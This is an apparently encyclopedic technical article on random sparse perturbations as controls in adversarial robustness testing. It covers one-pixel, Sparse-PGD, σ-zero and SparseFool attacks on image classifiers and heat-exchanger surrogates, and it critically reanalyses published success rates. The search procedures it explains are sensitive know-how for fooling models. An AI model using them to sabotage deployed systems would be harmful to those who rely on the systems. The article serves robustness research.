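# Random sparse perturbations as a control for adversarial robustness tests

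## Sparse perturbations, optimised attacks and the purpose of a random control

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the model. They slightly change test inputs that the model handles well and count how often the output goes wrong. A sparse attack changes only a few components of the input, such as three sensor readings out of a hundred or one pixel of a photograph. A search procedure looks for the components and new values that do the most harm. A random sparse control changes the same number of components within the same limits, but chooses both the components and their values at random.

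### Definitions and a small example

The input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). A perturbation δ is a second list of d numbers, and the model receives x + δ in place of x. The support of δ is the set of positions where δ is not zero. A perturbation is k-sparse if its support has at most k members. This condition is written ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and is called an ℓ0 constraint.

Sparsity limits how many inputs change but not how much each one changes, so a test also needs an amplitude bound. Some tests limit the size of the change, |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Others limit the replacement value, so that xᵢ + δᵢ can be anywhere in a permitted range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel. A test must also specify how it counts inputs. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, count a colour pixel once if any of its three channels changes. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, count every channel value separately, which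 gives a 32-by-32 colour image 3,072 modifiable inputs. The same k therefore allows different amounts of change in the two papers.

A toy classifier takes five inputs, each between 0 and 1. It computes the score x₁ − x₂ + 6x₃ + x₄ − x₅ and answers "A" if the score exceeds 3, otherwise "B". For the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7), the score is 4.8 and the answer is "A". With k = 1, a perturbation can replace one input with any value from 0 to 1. Lowering the third input to 0.5 reduces the score to 2.4 and changes the answer to "B". Changing any other single input lowers the score by at most 0.5, which is too little to change the answer. If the amplitude bound instead limits each change to 0.2, the third input can fall only to 0.7, the score stays at or above 3.6, and no 1-sparse perturbation succeeds.

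For a classifier, failure means that the label changes. A regression model has no label, so the tester must decide how far the output has to move to count as a failure. This distance is the margin. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked neural surrogates of a heat exchanger and set the margin at 10, 20, 30 or 40% relative L2 error, which is the Euclidean length of the error divided by that of the reference output.

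The success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attack causes a failure. Some researchers test only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack. But under the definitions of Cinà and colleagues, an image that the model already misclassifies needs zero changes and so counts as a success.

Random perturbations have two success rates. The per-draw rate is the share of single random perturbations that cause a failure. The best-of-N rate is the share of test inputs on which at least one of N draws causes a failure. In the toy example, a draw succeeds if it picks the third input (probability 1/5) and then a value below 0.6 (probability 0.6), so the per-draw rate is 12%. With ten independent draws, the probability of at least one failure is 72%.

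### How an optimised attack searches

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, split the attacker's task into choosing which inputs to change and choosing how strongly to change each one. The first choice is a combinatorial problem. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels and about 178 million possible supports (sets of pixels to change) of size three, each with a continuous range of colours to try. Finding the smallest harmful support is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it exactly in reasonable time for large inputs, so practical attacks take shortcuts.

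Su and colleagues used differential evolution, which needs only the model's output probabilities. Each candidate lists two coordinates and three colour values for every changed pixel. The search starts with 400 candidates, with coordinates drawn uniformly and colours from a bell curve around mid-range. Each generation creates 400 new candidates, called children, by taking one existing candidate at random and adding half the difference between two others. If the three have horizontal coordinates 10, 20 and 14, the child's coordinate is 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign inside the bracket; the standard rule takes the difference.) Each child is compared only with the parent that shares its index, and the one that does better on the attacker's objective, such as a high probability for a chosen wrong class, survives. This keeps the population varied for longer than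 if the best few candidates replaced all the others. The process runs for up to 100 generations. It optimises location and colour together, and an attacker can replace the class probability with a regression error without changing the rest of the method.

Gradient methods use more information because they have access to the model's internals. One backward pass computes how a small change to each input would affect the loss, the error score that the attacker wants to raise. The usual gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a step that raises the loss and then moves the result back to the nearest permitted perturbation. PGD suits permitted sets that contain the midpoint of any two members. The set of k-sparse perturbations does not have this property. For example, when k = 1, the average of a change to one pixel and a change to another alters both pixels and is no longer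 permitted. Zhong and Liu say that a direct sparse version of PGD is very likely to get trapped in local maxima.

Zhong and Liu's method, Sparse-PGD, writes the perturbation as an entry-by-entry product, δ = p × m. The magnitudes p hold a proposed change for every pixel. The mask m holds a 1 for each pixel the attack changes and a 0 elsewhere, with at most k ones. Sparse-PGD updates each magnitude by taking a step in the direction of the gradient's sign and clipping the result to the valid range. The mask is harder to update because its entries can only be 0 or 1, which rules out small steps. Sparse-PGD therefore keeps a continuous score for each pixel and updates the scores by gradient ascent. At every iteration, it sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 for the rest. Small changes in the scores often leave the same pixels in the top k, so if the mask has stayed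 the same for three iterations and the attack still fails, the algorithm draws new scores at random.

A second difficulty is that a gradient passing through the mask reaches only the k magnitudes in current use, so the others never improve. Zhong and Liu run one version with this sparse gradient and another that updates all the magnitudes, and combine the two.

σ-zero does not fix k in advance. It looks for the fewest changes that still produce a misclassification, and for that it needs a count with a slope. Cinà and colleagues replace "1 if δᵢ is not zero" by δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + 0.001). A change of 0.3 then counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack descends on the sum of this soft count, divided by d, and a misclassification loss that drops to zero once the label flips. Soft counts leave behind many tiny changes, so after each step the algorithm deletes every change smaller than a threshold.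 The threshold rises while the current image fools the model, which forces sparser solutions, and falls while it does not. The algorithm keeps the sparsest success that it has seen. One run per image yields a minimum count, and from those counts a researcher can read off the success rate at any k.

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) uses the fact that the decision boundary, the surface on which the model's label switches, is often nearly flat close to a given image. The method first finds a nearby point on the boundary with an existing dense attack, then replaces the boundary with the flat plane through that point. The plane has one weight per input, and the input with the largest weight needs the smallest change to reach it. SparseFool changes that input just enough to reach the plane, and moves on to the next largest weight if the valid range stops it short. It then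 checks the real model and starts again from the new point if the label has not changed. On the toy classifier, whose boundary is exactly flat, it would change only the third input, lowering it by 1.8/6 = 0.3 to the boundary at 0.6.

The check on the valid range matters a great deal. An earlier version of the method skipped this check and fooled a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, almost 100% of the time while changing 0.037% of the pixels. When Modas and colleagues clipped the resulting pixels to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%.

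These searches differ in how often they succeed, how many pixels they change and how long they take. On an adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero succeeded on 76.5% of images by changing at most 24 values, while SparseFool succeeded on 18.7%. Modas and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the one-pixel attack needed fewer pixels than SparseFool (0.15% against 1.07% on one network) but took about 100 seconds per image, compared with a third of a second for SparseFool. On handwritten digits, SparseFool needed fewer pixels and less time. An optimised success rate is thus a lower bound on what a perfect search would achieve, and how close it comes depends on the method and its evaluation budget, the number of times it may run the model on one test input.

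### What the control is for

Suppose an attack searches for three inputs to change and makes the model fail on 90% of the test set. Two different kinds of model could produce that result. One fails when almost any three inputs take unusual values, so the search contributed little, and a faulty sensor or a speck of dust would do as well as an adversary. The other withstands nearly all such changes and fails only on particular combinations that the search found.

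A random control tests whether a random change of the same size and sparsity would have the same effect as the optimised attack. It uses the same k and amplitude bound as the attack, but no feedback from the model. A random search that keeps whichever draws hurt the model most uses such feedback, so it is already an attack. In the toy example, the optimised attack succeeds every time and a random draw succeeds 12% of the time. The difference comes entirely from using the model to choose where to change the input and by how much.

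### Early noise controls

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", also compared adversarial changes with random noise. The paper searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the adversarial changes had an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 1. The network classified 51% of the noisy digits correctly, though they were hardly readable, and none of the adversarial ones. The contrast is striking, but the noise was about sixteen times stronger than the attack, so the two were poorly matched in size.

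One of their tables gives a better-matched comparison. Three networks with test error rates of 2.0 to 2.1% had error rates of 2.2 to 2.6% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 100% under adversarial changes of about the same size. Szegedy and colleagues took adversarial examples to lie in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Both the attack and the noise could alter every pixel, so the control matched the attack's amplitude, but there was no sparsity to match.

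Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, ran what they called control experiments, using random noise to test a defence. They wanted to know whether training on adversarial examples protects a network because the examples are adversarial or merely because they are perturbed. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits, and an adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise with the same maximum change per pixel still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gave a theoretical account of the gap between attack and noise. Where decision boundaries are flat enough, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to have the same effect. For an MNIST digit, d is 784, the number of pixels, so the factor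 is 28.

Random changes to a few pixels were introduced as an attack. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) picked single pixels at random, overwrote them with a strong value, and checked whether the label changed. They reported both the per-draw and best-of-N rates under other names: their algorithm returned the share of draws that flipped the label, and a separate plot showed the share of images with at least one such draw. On CIFAR-10, at the strongest setting, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels were enough to flip the label. But that setting could push a pixel far outside the range of any valid image, as they acknowledged, so the 80% mostly reflects how large the change was allowed to be. They then built a guided search that stayed within the valid range.

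*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) matched a sparse random control to sparse attacks. For two attacks that push pixels to their minimum or maximum, the researchers counted the altered pixels and flipped an equal number at random. For dense attacks, they added Gaussian noise of equal average length. They used the noisy images to check that their detector responded specifically to adversarial changes, not to any disturbance of that size.

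Later the same year, Su and colleagues compared random one-pixel changes with their attack, which uses differential evolution. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the attack succeeded on 68.7, 72.9 and 63.5% of images, and random search on 49.7, 41.7 and 15.6%. The random rates are best-of-N rates, and N is uncertain because Su and colleagues report 100 random tries per image but, in the next paragraph, 80,000 evaluations for both methods. The test images also came from a version of CIFAR-10 that already contained blurring and random bad pixels. On the original images, the attack succeeded on only 22.6 to 35.2%, and Su and colleagues report no random-search rate for those images.

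The control then became a common check on new attacks. Modas and colleagues compared their attack, SparseFool, with random perturbations that changed the median number of values SparseFool changed, to show that their algorithm chose its pixels well. Roy and colleagues instead drew a conclusion about the model. They took the near-zero success rate of random perturbations as confirmation that the vulnerabilities they found were "structural".

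## How a random sparse control is built and matched to an attack

To build a random sparse control, a tester needs the model, the test inputs, the attack's k and amplitude bound, and a number of draws N. For each test input x, the procedure is:

1. Draw k of the d positions at random without replacement, all with equal probability.
2. Draw a value for each of these positions from a fixed distribution.
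3. Add each value to the original input at its position, or put it in the original's place.
4. Clip any result outside the valid range to the nearest permitted value.
5. Run the model on the perturbed input.
6. Apply the failure criterion and record the verdict.
7. Go back to the original x and repeat until there are N verdicts.

The model's output on one random perturbation must not influence how later ones are drawn. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, describe the dense version of this control as a naive adversarial attack that draws noise without regard to the sample, scales it to the desired size, adds it to the sample and clips the result.

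Repeated draws and rounding can both cause small errors in step 1. The heat-exchanger surrogates of Roy and colleagues have 102 inputs, so with k = 10, ten independent draws would repeat at least one position 37% of the time and change fewer than ten inputs. The attack on these surrogates stores each position as a real number and rounds it to the nearest index. A control that drew positions uniformly in this encoding would pick the first and last inputs half as often as the others, because only half an interval rounds to each of them. On three of the four surrogates, every successful single-input attack changed one of the same two inputs. One of these is the inlet velocity, which is the first input, so picking it less often would make the control too weak.

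### Drawing the values

The simplest choice is to draw each change uniformly between −a and a. Another is to set each change to −a or a at random. Both satisfy the limit |δᵢ| ≤ a, but uniform changes are smaller on average. Their mean square is a²/3, which gives a root-mean-square change of about 0.58a, compared with a for changes at the bound.

The toy classifier from the previous section shows how much this can matter. It fails only if the third of its five inputs falls by at least 0.3. With k = 1 and a = 0.35, a uniform draw succeeds with probability 1/5 × 0.05/0.70, or 1.4%, and a random sign succeeds with probability 1/5 × 1/2, or 10%. An optimised attack always succeeds under this bound, so the attack-to-random ratio is 70 with the uniform control and 10 with the random-sign control, for the same model, attack and bound.

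Salt-and-pepper noise sets each chosen input to the minimum or maximum of the valid range. These large changes do not always do more harm than smaller ones. On the toy classifier, salt-and-pepper noise succeeds in 10% of draws, compared with 12% for uniform replacement from 0 to 1, because half of the salt-and-pepper draws on the third input raise it to 1, which only makes answer "A" harder to change. Salt-and-pepper noise also usually selects each pixel independently with a fixed probability, so the number of selected pixels varies, whereas a sparse control has to fix that number. If the average is three out of 1,024, only 22% of draws select exactly three and 35% select more.

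Su and colleagues draw their starting colours from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127, so about 32% of the values fall outside the range 0 to 255. A control that copied this distribution and clipped it would set those values to 0 or 255 and spread the rest between them.

### Adding a value or replacing one

When the control adds a value to the original input, the size of the change does not depend on that input unless the result is clipped. When the control replaces the original value xᵢ with v, the change is v − xᵢ. If v is uniform between −a and a, the mean square of the change is a²/3 + xᵢ², so the typical change is larger when the original is further from the middle of the replacement range.

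In both the attack and the control, Roy and colleagues replace the chosen inputs with new values. The control draws these uniformly from −1 to 1 in standardised units, where 0 is the training mean and 1 is one standard deviation above it. This range limits the new value rather than the size of the change, although the paper calls it a "±1σ perturbation bound". An input at the mean moves by at most 1 standard deviation, with a root mean square of 0.58. One hundred of the 102 inputs describe the heat flux along a wall, which follows half a sine wave and is close to zero at both ends. Zero flux is about −2.0 in standardised units, so a replacement there moves the input by between 1 and 3 standard deviations, with a root mean square of 2.1. In the three-input attacks on S-DeepONet, the surrogate that reads the profile as a sequence, the average change near the right-hand end reached about two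 standard deviations.

Replacing a pixel's value can also leave it unchanged. Most of the background of a handwritten digit is already black, so half of the salt-and-pepper draws that land there change nothing, and the perturbation makes fewer than k changes.

### Clipping

Clipping shrinks additive noise. *Noisier2Noise* (2019), a paper on image denoising, points out that clipping distorts the noise most for pixels near the limits of their range. For example, it removes any noise that would brighten a white pixel.

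Suppose two inputs with an allowed range of 0 to 1 have the values 0.9 and 0.4, and the control adds 0.3 to both. Clipping limits the first input's rise to 0.1, so the perturbation has length 0.32 instead of 0.42. Rauber and Bethge give an exact way to restore the intended length by rescaling the perturbation. After clipping, each input changes by its scaled amount or by the distance to its limit, whichever is smaller. Their algorithm sorts the inputs by the scaling factor at which each reaches its limit, then finds the factor that gives the intended length after clipping. In the example, the second input would have to rise by 0.41.

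Rescaling works if the bound is on the perturbation's overall length. If each change may be at most 0.3, the rescaled perturbation exceeds that limit. With k = 1 there may be no solution, since an input of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1. If the bound is a on each change, a tester can instead draw each change directly from the permitted interval, which runs from the larger of −a and −xᵢ to the smaller of a and 1 − xᵢ. No draw then needs clipping, but the average change is no longer zero for inputs near 0 or 1.

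An optimised attack has to respect the limits while it searches, because clipping only the finished perturbation can make the attack look much weaker than it is. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to any one value of an image at 16/255. The APGD-ℓ1 attack succeeded on 46.7% of images when they ran it without the cap and clipped the result, and on 92.2% when they enforced the cap at every step. For another attack, FMN-ℓ1, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. Clipping at the end is harmless for a random control, which has no search to disrupt.

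### Pixels, colour channels and patches

If k counts colour pixels, k = 3 allows up to nine changed channel values. A control that drew nine channel values from the whole image would usually change one channel in each of nine pixels, which is a different kind of disturbance from giving three pixels entirely new colours. *USAD* (2026), which tests a detector of adversarial inputs against Sparse-PGD, allows up to 100 changed pixels, or 300 channel values.

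The control should also match how the attack arranges its pixels. *FocusBranch* (2026), a paper on verifying robustness to sparse changes, distinguishes scattered few-pixel attacks from patch attacks, in which the changed pixels must also be close together. The natural control for a patch attack is a patch of the same shape at a random location.

### Counting successes

The per-draw rate and the best-of-N rate can differ widely, and neither determines the other. Suppose a tester makes 50 draws on each of 100 test inputs. If every input has a 1% chance of failing on any draw, the expected per-draw rate is 1% and the expected best-of-50 rate is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. If instead one input fails on every draw and the other 99 never fail, both rates are 1%. A tester who reports both rates can therefore distinguish a model with a slight weakness on every input from a model with one fragile input.

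Roy and colleagues made 50 random draws on each of 310 test inputs and report one success rate for each setting. The rates (0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.6% and so on) all correspond to whole numbers of inputs out of 310, so they are probably best-of-50 rates, which count an input as a success if any of its 50 draws succeeded. If so, a reported 0.3% means one input had at least one successful draw, and the per-draw rate could be anywhere from 1 to 50 in 15,500.

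Repeated runs of an optimised attack raise the same issue. Shirian and colleagues ran APGD-ℓ1 five times per image and kept the run with the highest loss, which raised the attack's success rate on one ImageNet model from 88.7% to 92.4%. This is close to, but not the same as, a best-of-5 rate, because the run with the highest loss may not change the label even when another run does.

### What has to match

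| Setting | What the attack and the control should share |
|---|---|
| k | The same unit (pixels or single values) and the same maximum number of changes |
| Amplitude bound | The same limit on the change, or the same range for the replacement value |
| Realised magnitude | Similar sizes after clipping, measured on each input |
| Feasibility rules | The same definition of a valid input, and the same treatment of invalid ones |
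| Test inputs | The same inputs, with the same rule for those the model already gets wrong |
| Failure criterion | The same margin and the same reference output |
| Evaluation budget | The same number of model runs per input, or both numbers stated |

In the heat-exchanger study, each replacement value must lie within one standard deviation of the training mean, but the altered heat-flux profile does not have to remain a sine wave. A control limited to smooth profiles would therefore be more restricted than the attack.

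The choice of test inputs can change a success rate considerably. The single-input attack of Roy and colleagues succeeded against S-DeepONet on 17.1% of all 310 test inputs at the 30% margin. In their separate comparison with a gradient attack, the rate for the same setting is 26%. Every rate in that comparison is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a sample of 50 inputs. Dividing 26% by the random control's success rate on the full test set would inflate the ratio of attack to control success by about half.

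For a regression model, the tester also has to choose a reference output. Roy and colleagues compare the perturbed prediction with the model's own clean prediction, not with the simulated flow field. Scoring a control against the simulation would include the model's ordinary error of about 1.5%.

In their study, the attack gets far more model runs than the control. It keeps 40 candidates for each permitted change and runs for up to 150 generations, which allows about 6,000 model runs per test input at k = 1 and 60,000 at k = 10, before a final step that refines the values. The control gets 50 runs per input, which limits what can be concluded from its near-zero rates.

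### Matching the realised size

A random control and an attack with the same bounds can still differ in the size of their changes, because an optimised attack can push every change to its limit, while uniform draws mostly fall short of it. Shirian and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they examined whether ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all absolute changes, need large changes to a few values. Their capped attack produced more evenly spread perturbations, but possibly only because it used less of the total budget.

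To rule this out, they took each successful capped perturbation, measured its ℓ1 size, and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget. The two sizes had to agree within 0.25%, and the typical mismatch was far smaller. In 4,367 such pairs from CIFAR-10, the median largest change was 0.063 with the cap and 0.306 without. The median effective support, which measures how many values share the change, was 90 with the cap and 37 without. Total size therefore did not cause the difference in shape.

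Both perturbations in each pair came from an optimised attack, so the experiment does not show how random noise performs. The uncapped attack's 99.3% success rate covers only images on which the capped attack had already succeeded, not the whole test set.

The same matching procedure works for a random control. The tester records the size of the attack's perturbation on each input, scales a random k-sparse perturbation to the same size after clipping, and reports any remaining mismatch. The comparison must include the inputs on which the attack failed, or both success rates must be computed on the same subset. Sometimes the randomly chosen coordinates cannot change enough to reach the required size, and the tester should report how often this happens. Shuffling the attack's changes to random positions would keep the size exactly the same, apart from clipping, but would randomise only the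 positions.

Roy and colleagues matched the range of replacement values in their control to that of the attack, although they describe the random perturbations as "of equal magnitude". Because the standardised inputs have a variance of about 1, a random replacement moves an input by a root mean square of roughly 1.15 standard deviations. The attack on S-DeepONet moved inputs by an average of about two standard deviations near the end of the profile. Some of the gap between attack and control may therefore come from the size of the changes.

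## Published comparisons of random and optimised sparse perturbations

### Random replacements in the heat-exchanger surrogates

Roy and colleagues ran their attack and their random control on four surrogates of the heat exchanger. Each surrogate takes 102 inputs (inlet velocity, inlet temperature and 100 heat-flux values) and predicts the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. The four networks process these inputs differently. MIMONet concatenates the encoded inputs with the encoded position of an output point and feeds the result to another network. NOMAD multiplies the two encodings and decodes the product. S-DeepONet processes the heat-flux profile point by point. POD-DeepONet predicts weights for 32 fixed patterns per output quantity and sums the weighted patterns.

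The table gives their results at the 30% margin, with 50 random draws on each of the 310 test inputs.

| Surrogate | k | Random success (%) | Average random error (%) | Attack success (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 29 |
| | 3 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 13.1 | 41 |
| | 5 | 0.3 | 14.1 | 22.6 | 70 |
| | 10 | 0.6 | 17.6 | 36.1 | 56 |
| NOMAD | 1 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 8.6 | ∞ |
| | 3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 22.6 | ∞ |
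| | 5 | 0.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 | 74 |
| | 10 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 62.3 | 39 |
| POD-DeepONet | 1 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 24.5 | 38 |
| | 3 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 25.2 | 13 |
| | 5 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 28.4 | 7 |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 18.1 | 29.6 | 3 |
| S-DeepONet | 1 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 17.1 | 53 |
| | 3 | 1.0 | 16.3 | 94.5 | 98 |
| | 5 | 3.9 | 18.8 | 100 | 26 |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 22.9 | 100 | 11 |

The largest finite ratio is 98, for S-DeepONet at k = 3, where the attack succeeded on 293 inputs and the random control succeeded on 3. The ratios for NOMAD at k = 1 and k = 3 are infinite because the control never succeeded.

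On POD-DeepONet, the ratio falls from 38 to 3 as k grows. This surrogate's predictions depend almost entirely on one input, so nine further changes add little to the attack. The 32 fixed patterns also limit the error, which never exceeded 37%. The random control gains much more from a larger k, because every extra change gives it another chance to select the dominant input.

Roy and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits "structured vulnerability subspaces rather than inherent input-output instability". They describe the random rates as 10 to 100 times lower than the attack's, although their results include ratios of 3 and 7.

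### What the random success rates count

Roy and colleagues do not say how they combined the 50 draws, but these are almost certainly best-of-50 rates, judging by the ratios and average errors they report.

The ratios indicate that the random rates are based on test inputs rather than individual draws. For NOMAD at k = 5, a ratio of 74 and an attack rate of 47.7% imply a random rate between 0.640% and 0.650%. Out of 15,500 draws, only a count of 100 falls in that range. The same calculation gives exactly 50 draws for MIMONet at k = 5 and for S-DeepONet at k = 1. A per-draw rate could correspond to any whole number of draws, but multiples of 50 would be expected if each input contributed a single result.

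That verdict could still mean that an input counts as a failure if any of its draws exceeds the margin, if most of them do, or if their average does. The average random error on POD-DeepONet shows which rule was used. At k = 1, a draw selects the one sensitive value about once in 102 times, and changing any of the 100 heat-flux values has almost no effect. Even if every draw that selected the sensitive value caused a 37% error, the average over all draws would be 37/102, or about 0.4%. The reported average is 4.9%, which is too high to be an average over all draws.

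An average of the largest error in each set of 50 draws fits much better. The chance that at least one of 50 draws selects the sensitive input is 1 − (101/102)⁵⁰, or 39%. On average, a random replacement moves that input about half as far as the most distant permitted value would. The attack's average error on this surrogate is about 25%, so if the error grows in proportion to the move, a random draw that selects the sensitive input should cause an error of about 13%. Multiplying 39% by 13% gives 5%.

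The growth with k supports the same reading. A draw is ten times as likely to select the sensitive input at k = 10 as at k = 1, so an average over all draws should grow about tenfold. The reported average grows less than fourfold, from 4.9% to 18.1%. The chance that at least one of 50 draws selects the sensitive input rises only from 39% to 99%, which limits the growth of the reported average.

The per-draw rates may be much lower. For S-DeepONet at k = 10, 27 inputs failed, so the per-draw rate could be as low as 27/15,500, or 0.17%.

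### The failure margin and the test inputs

The low random rates depend heavily on the 30% margin. At k = 10, the average random error is between 17.6% and 22.9%, below the margin but more than ten times the surrogates' ordinary error. Roy and colleagues report no random rates at the other margins.

Their averages nevertheless imply a minimum random rate at the 10% margin, if they are averages of the largest error in 50 draws. On S-DeepONet at k = 10, random changes pushed 8.7% of inputs past 30% error. Suppose none of those errors exceeded 62.8%, the largest the attack found. If all the other inputs had stayed at or below 10%, the average could have been at most 0.087 × 62.8 + 0.913 × 10, or 14.6%. The reported average is 22.9%, and the other inputs' errors were no higher than 30%, so about half of all inputs or more must have passed the 10% margin.

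For the other three surrogates, the same calculation gives minimum success rates of 37 to 44% for random perturbations. The attack succeeds on every input in all these settings, so at the 10% margin the attack-to-random ratio for k = 10 is at most about 2 on S-DeepONet and 2.7 on the others. At the 30% margin, it is 11 on S-DeepONet and as high as 56 on MIMONet. For k = 1, the average random errors are too small to give a useful minimum.

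The attack and the control also do not seem to have used the same test inputs in every setting. Three of the attack rates (8.6, 13.1 and 29.6%) do not correspond to any whole number out of 310, and the 95% confidence intervals that Roy and colleagues give for the attack rates suggest smaller samples. For POD-DeepONet at k = 10, the interval is 21.8 to 38.8%, which matches 32 successes out of 108 inputs. With 310 inputs, it would be about 24.8 to 34.9%. The intervals for MIMONet at k = 3 and NOMAD at k = 1 match 20 successes out of 153 and 19 out of 221. About half of the 16 intervals are too wide for 310 inputs. If the missing inputs were easier or harder to attack than the rest, the ratios in those settings are too low or too high, respectively.

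### Random colour values on ImageNet

Random sparse changes have succeeded more often on photographs. In 2018, Modas and colleagues compared their SparseFool attack with random changes on 4,000 ImageNet images. For each colour channel, they took the median number of values that SparseFool had changed. They then picked that many values at random in each image and set each to 0 or 255.

These random changes altered the label of 18.2% of images on VGG-16, 13.2% on ResNet-101, 14.5% on DenseNet-161 and 9.6% on Inception-v3. SparseFool succeeded on every image, so its success rates were 5.5, 7.6, 6.9 and 10.4 times as high, respectively. A change counted as a success only if it altered the network's own label for the original image, so ordinary classification mistakes did not inflate the rates. Modas and colleagues do not say how many random draws they made per image. If they made only one, these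 are per-draw rates, and the share of images altered by at least one of several draws would be higher.

The random control failed on most images even though its changes were large. If 0 and 255 are equally likely, it moves a colour value by 127.5 levels on average, whatever the original value. SparseFool can succeed with much smaller changes. In a separate test on 100 ImageNet images, Modas and colleagues limited how far SparseFool could move each value, and it still succeeded on all of them. Raising the limit above about 25 levels barely reduced the number of pixels it needed.

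The control matches SparseFool less exactly in the number of changes. It makes the median number of changes on every image, regardless of how many SparseFool needed for that image. It also draws positions separately for each channel, so its changes cover more pixels than SparseFool's whenever SparseFool altered several channels of the same pixel.

Several differences between the studies could explain why most of the random rates for the heat exchanger are below 2%. The random colour values are the most extreme an image allows, whereas the heat-exchanger replacements stay within one standard deviation of the training mean. The photographs also received more changes. SparseFool altered 0.14 to 0.29% of the pixels, or about 70 to 145 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, while the heat-exchanger control changed at most ten inputs.

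The failure criteria also differ. A slight disturbance can change the label of a photograph close to a decision boundary. In the heat-exchanger tests, error is measured against the surrogate's own clean prediction, so every input starts at zero error and the prediction has to move by the full 30% to count as a failure. Because all of these conditions differ at once, comparing the two sets of rates cannot show which matters most.

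### One random pixel on CIFAR-10

The gap between random and optimised changes was smaller in Su and colleagues' one-pixel experiments. The attack-to-random ratio was 1.4 on an all-convolutional network, 1.7 on Network in Network and 4.1 on VGG16.

Success rates differ much more between the networks for random search than for the attack. By attack rate, VGG16 is only slightly more robust than the other two networks, but random search succeeded about three times as often on the others as on VGG16. Su and colleagues infer that pixels able to change the label are common on those two networks and rarer on VGG16. This result may not hold for cleaner images, since on the original CIFAR-10 test set the attack succeeded more often on VGG16 (31.4%) than on the all-convolutional network (22.6%).

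Several choices make success easier here than in the heat-exchanger study. A changed pixel can take any colour, and only one of many random tries has to succeed. Su and colleagues also kept images that the networks had misclassified, apparently treating the predicted label as the correct one. Some of these images probably lie close to a decision boundary.

The interpretation of random search's 15.6% success rate on VGG16 depends on whether the search had 100 or 80,000 tries per image. With 100 tries, it would reach fewer than a tenth of the 1,024 pixels, usually with a single colour each. The low rate on VGG16 could then simply reflect too few tries, and success on half the images for the all-convolutional network would be remarkable. With 80,000 tries, random search would visit each pixel about 78 times on average, so the low rate on VGG16 would be much stronger evidence that harmful changes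 are rare.

The attack may have had a larger budget than either figure suggests. Su and colleagues ran nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the attack as successful if any search reached its target class. Each search could run the model about 40,000 times.

### Random locations with optimised values

A control can also randomise only the positions of the changes and leave their values to the attack. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, did this for part of a perturbation. They studied attacks that train a generator, a neural network that produces a sparse perturbation for any image in a single pass. They trained the generators against one ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, and tested the perturbations on ten others. Each colour value could change by at most 10/255, and the target was to change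 10% of the pixels, far more than in the other image studies.

For every image, the generator outputs a mask that selects the pixels to change, along with proposed values for all pixels, including those outside the mask. The mask shifts between epochs, which are complete passes through the training data. Song and Jung wanted to know whether the generator was dropping useful pixels along the way, so they tested two enlarged versions of each perturbation:

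- The restored version added back the pixels that the generator had dropped since the previous epoch.
- The random version added equally many pixels, picked at random from those outside the mask in both epochs.

Both versions used the generator's current values for the added pixels, and both changed the same number of pixels in each image.

The clearest difference came in epoch 13 of training GPG, an existing attack, by its usual method. The unmodified perturbations changed 12.0% of the pixels and fooled the ten classifiers on 19.9% of images on average. Restoring the dropped pixels, another 6.7% of each image, raised the success rate by 9.2 percentage points, while adding random pixels raised it by 1.6 points. Song and Jung call the difference between these two gains, here 7.6 points, the restore excess. It ranged from 4.7 to 7.6 points over the ten epochs they tested.

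They also trained GPG with their own method, which adjusts how strongly training favours sparsity after each epoch to bring the share of changed pixels to the target. The excess was then between 0.8 and 4.1 points, which suggests that the generator was dropping less effective pixels. Random additions lowered the success rate by 0.25 to 0.89 points.

In this experiment, extra changes at random positions did little to strengthen the attack, even with values from a trained generator. However, the random pixels may have been at a disadvantage, because the part of the training that rewards misclassification acts only on values inside the mask, and the restored pixels had been inside it one epoch earlier. Song and Jung also used a single random seed to draw the positions, and their results come from one training run per setting.

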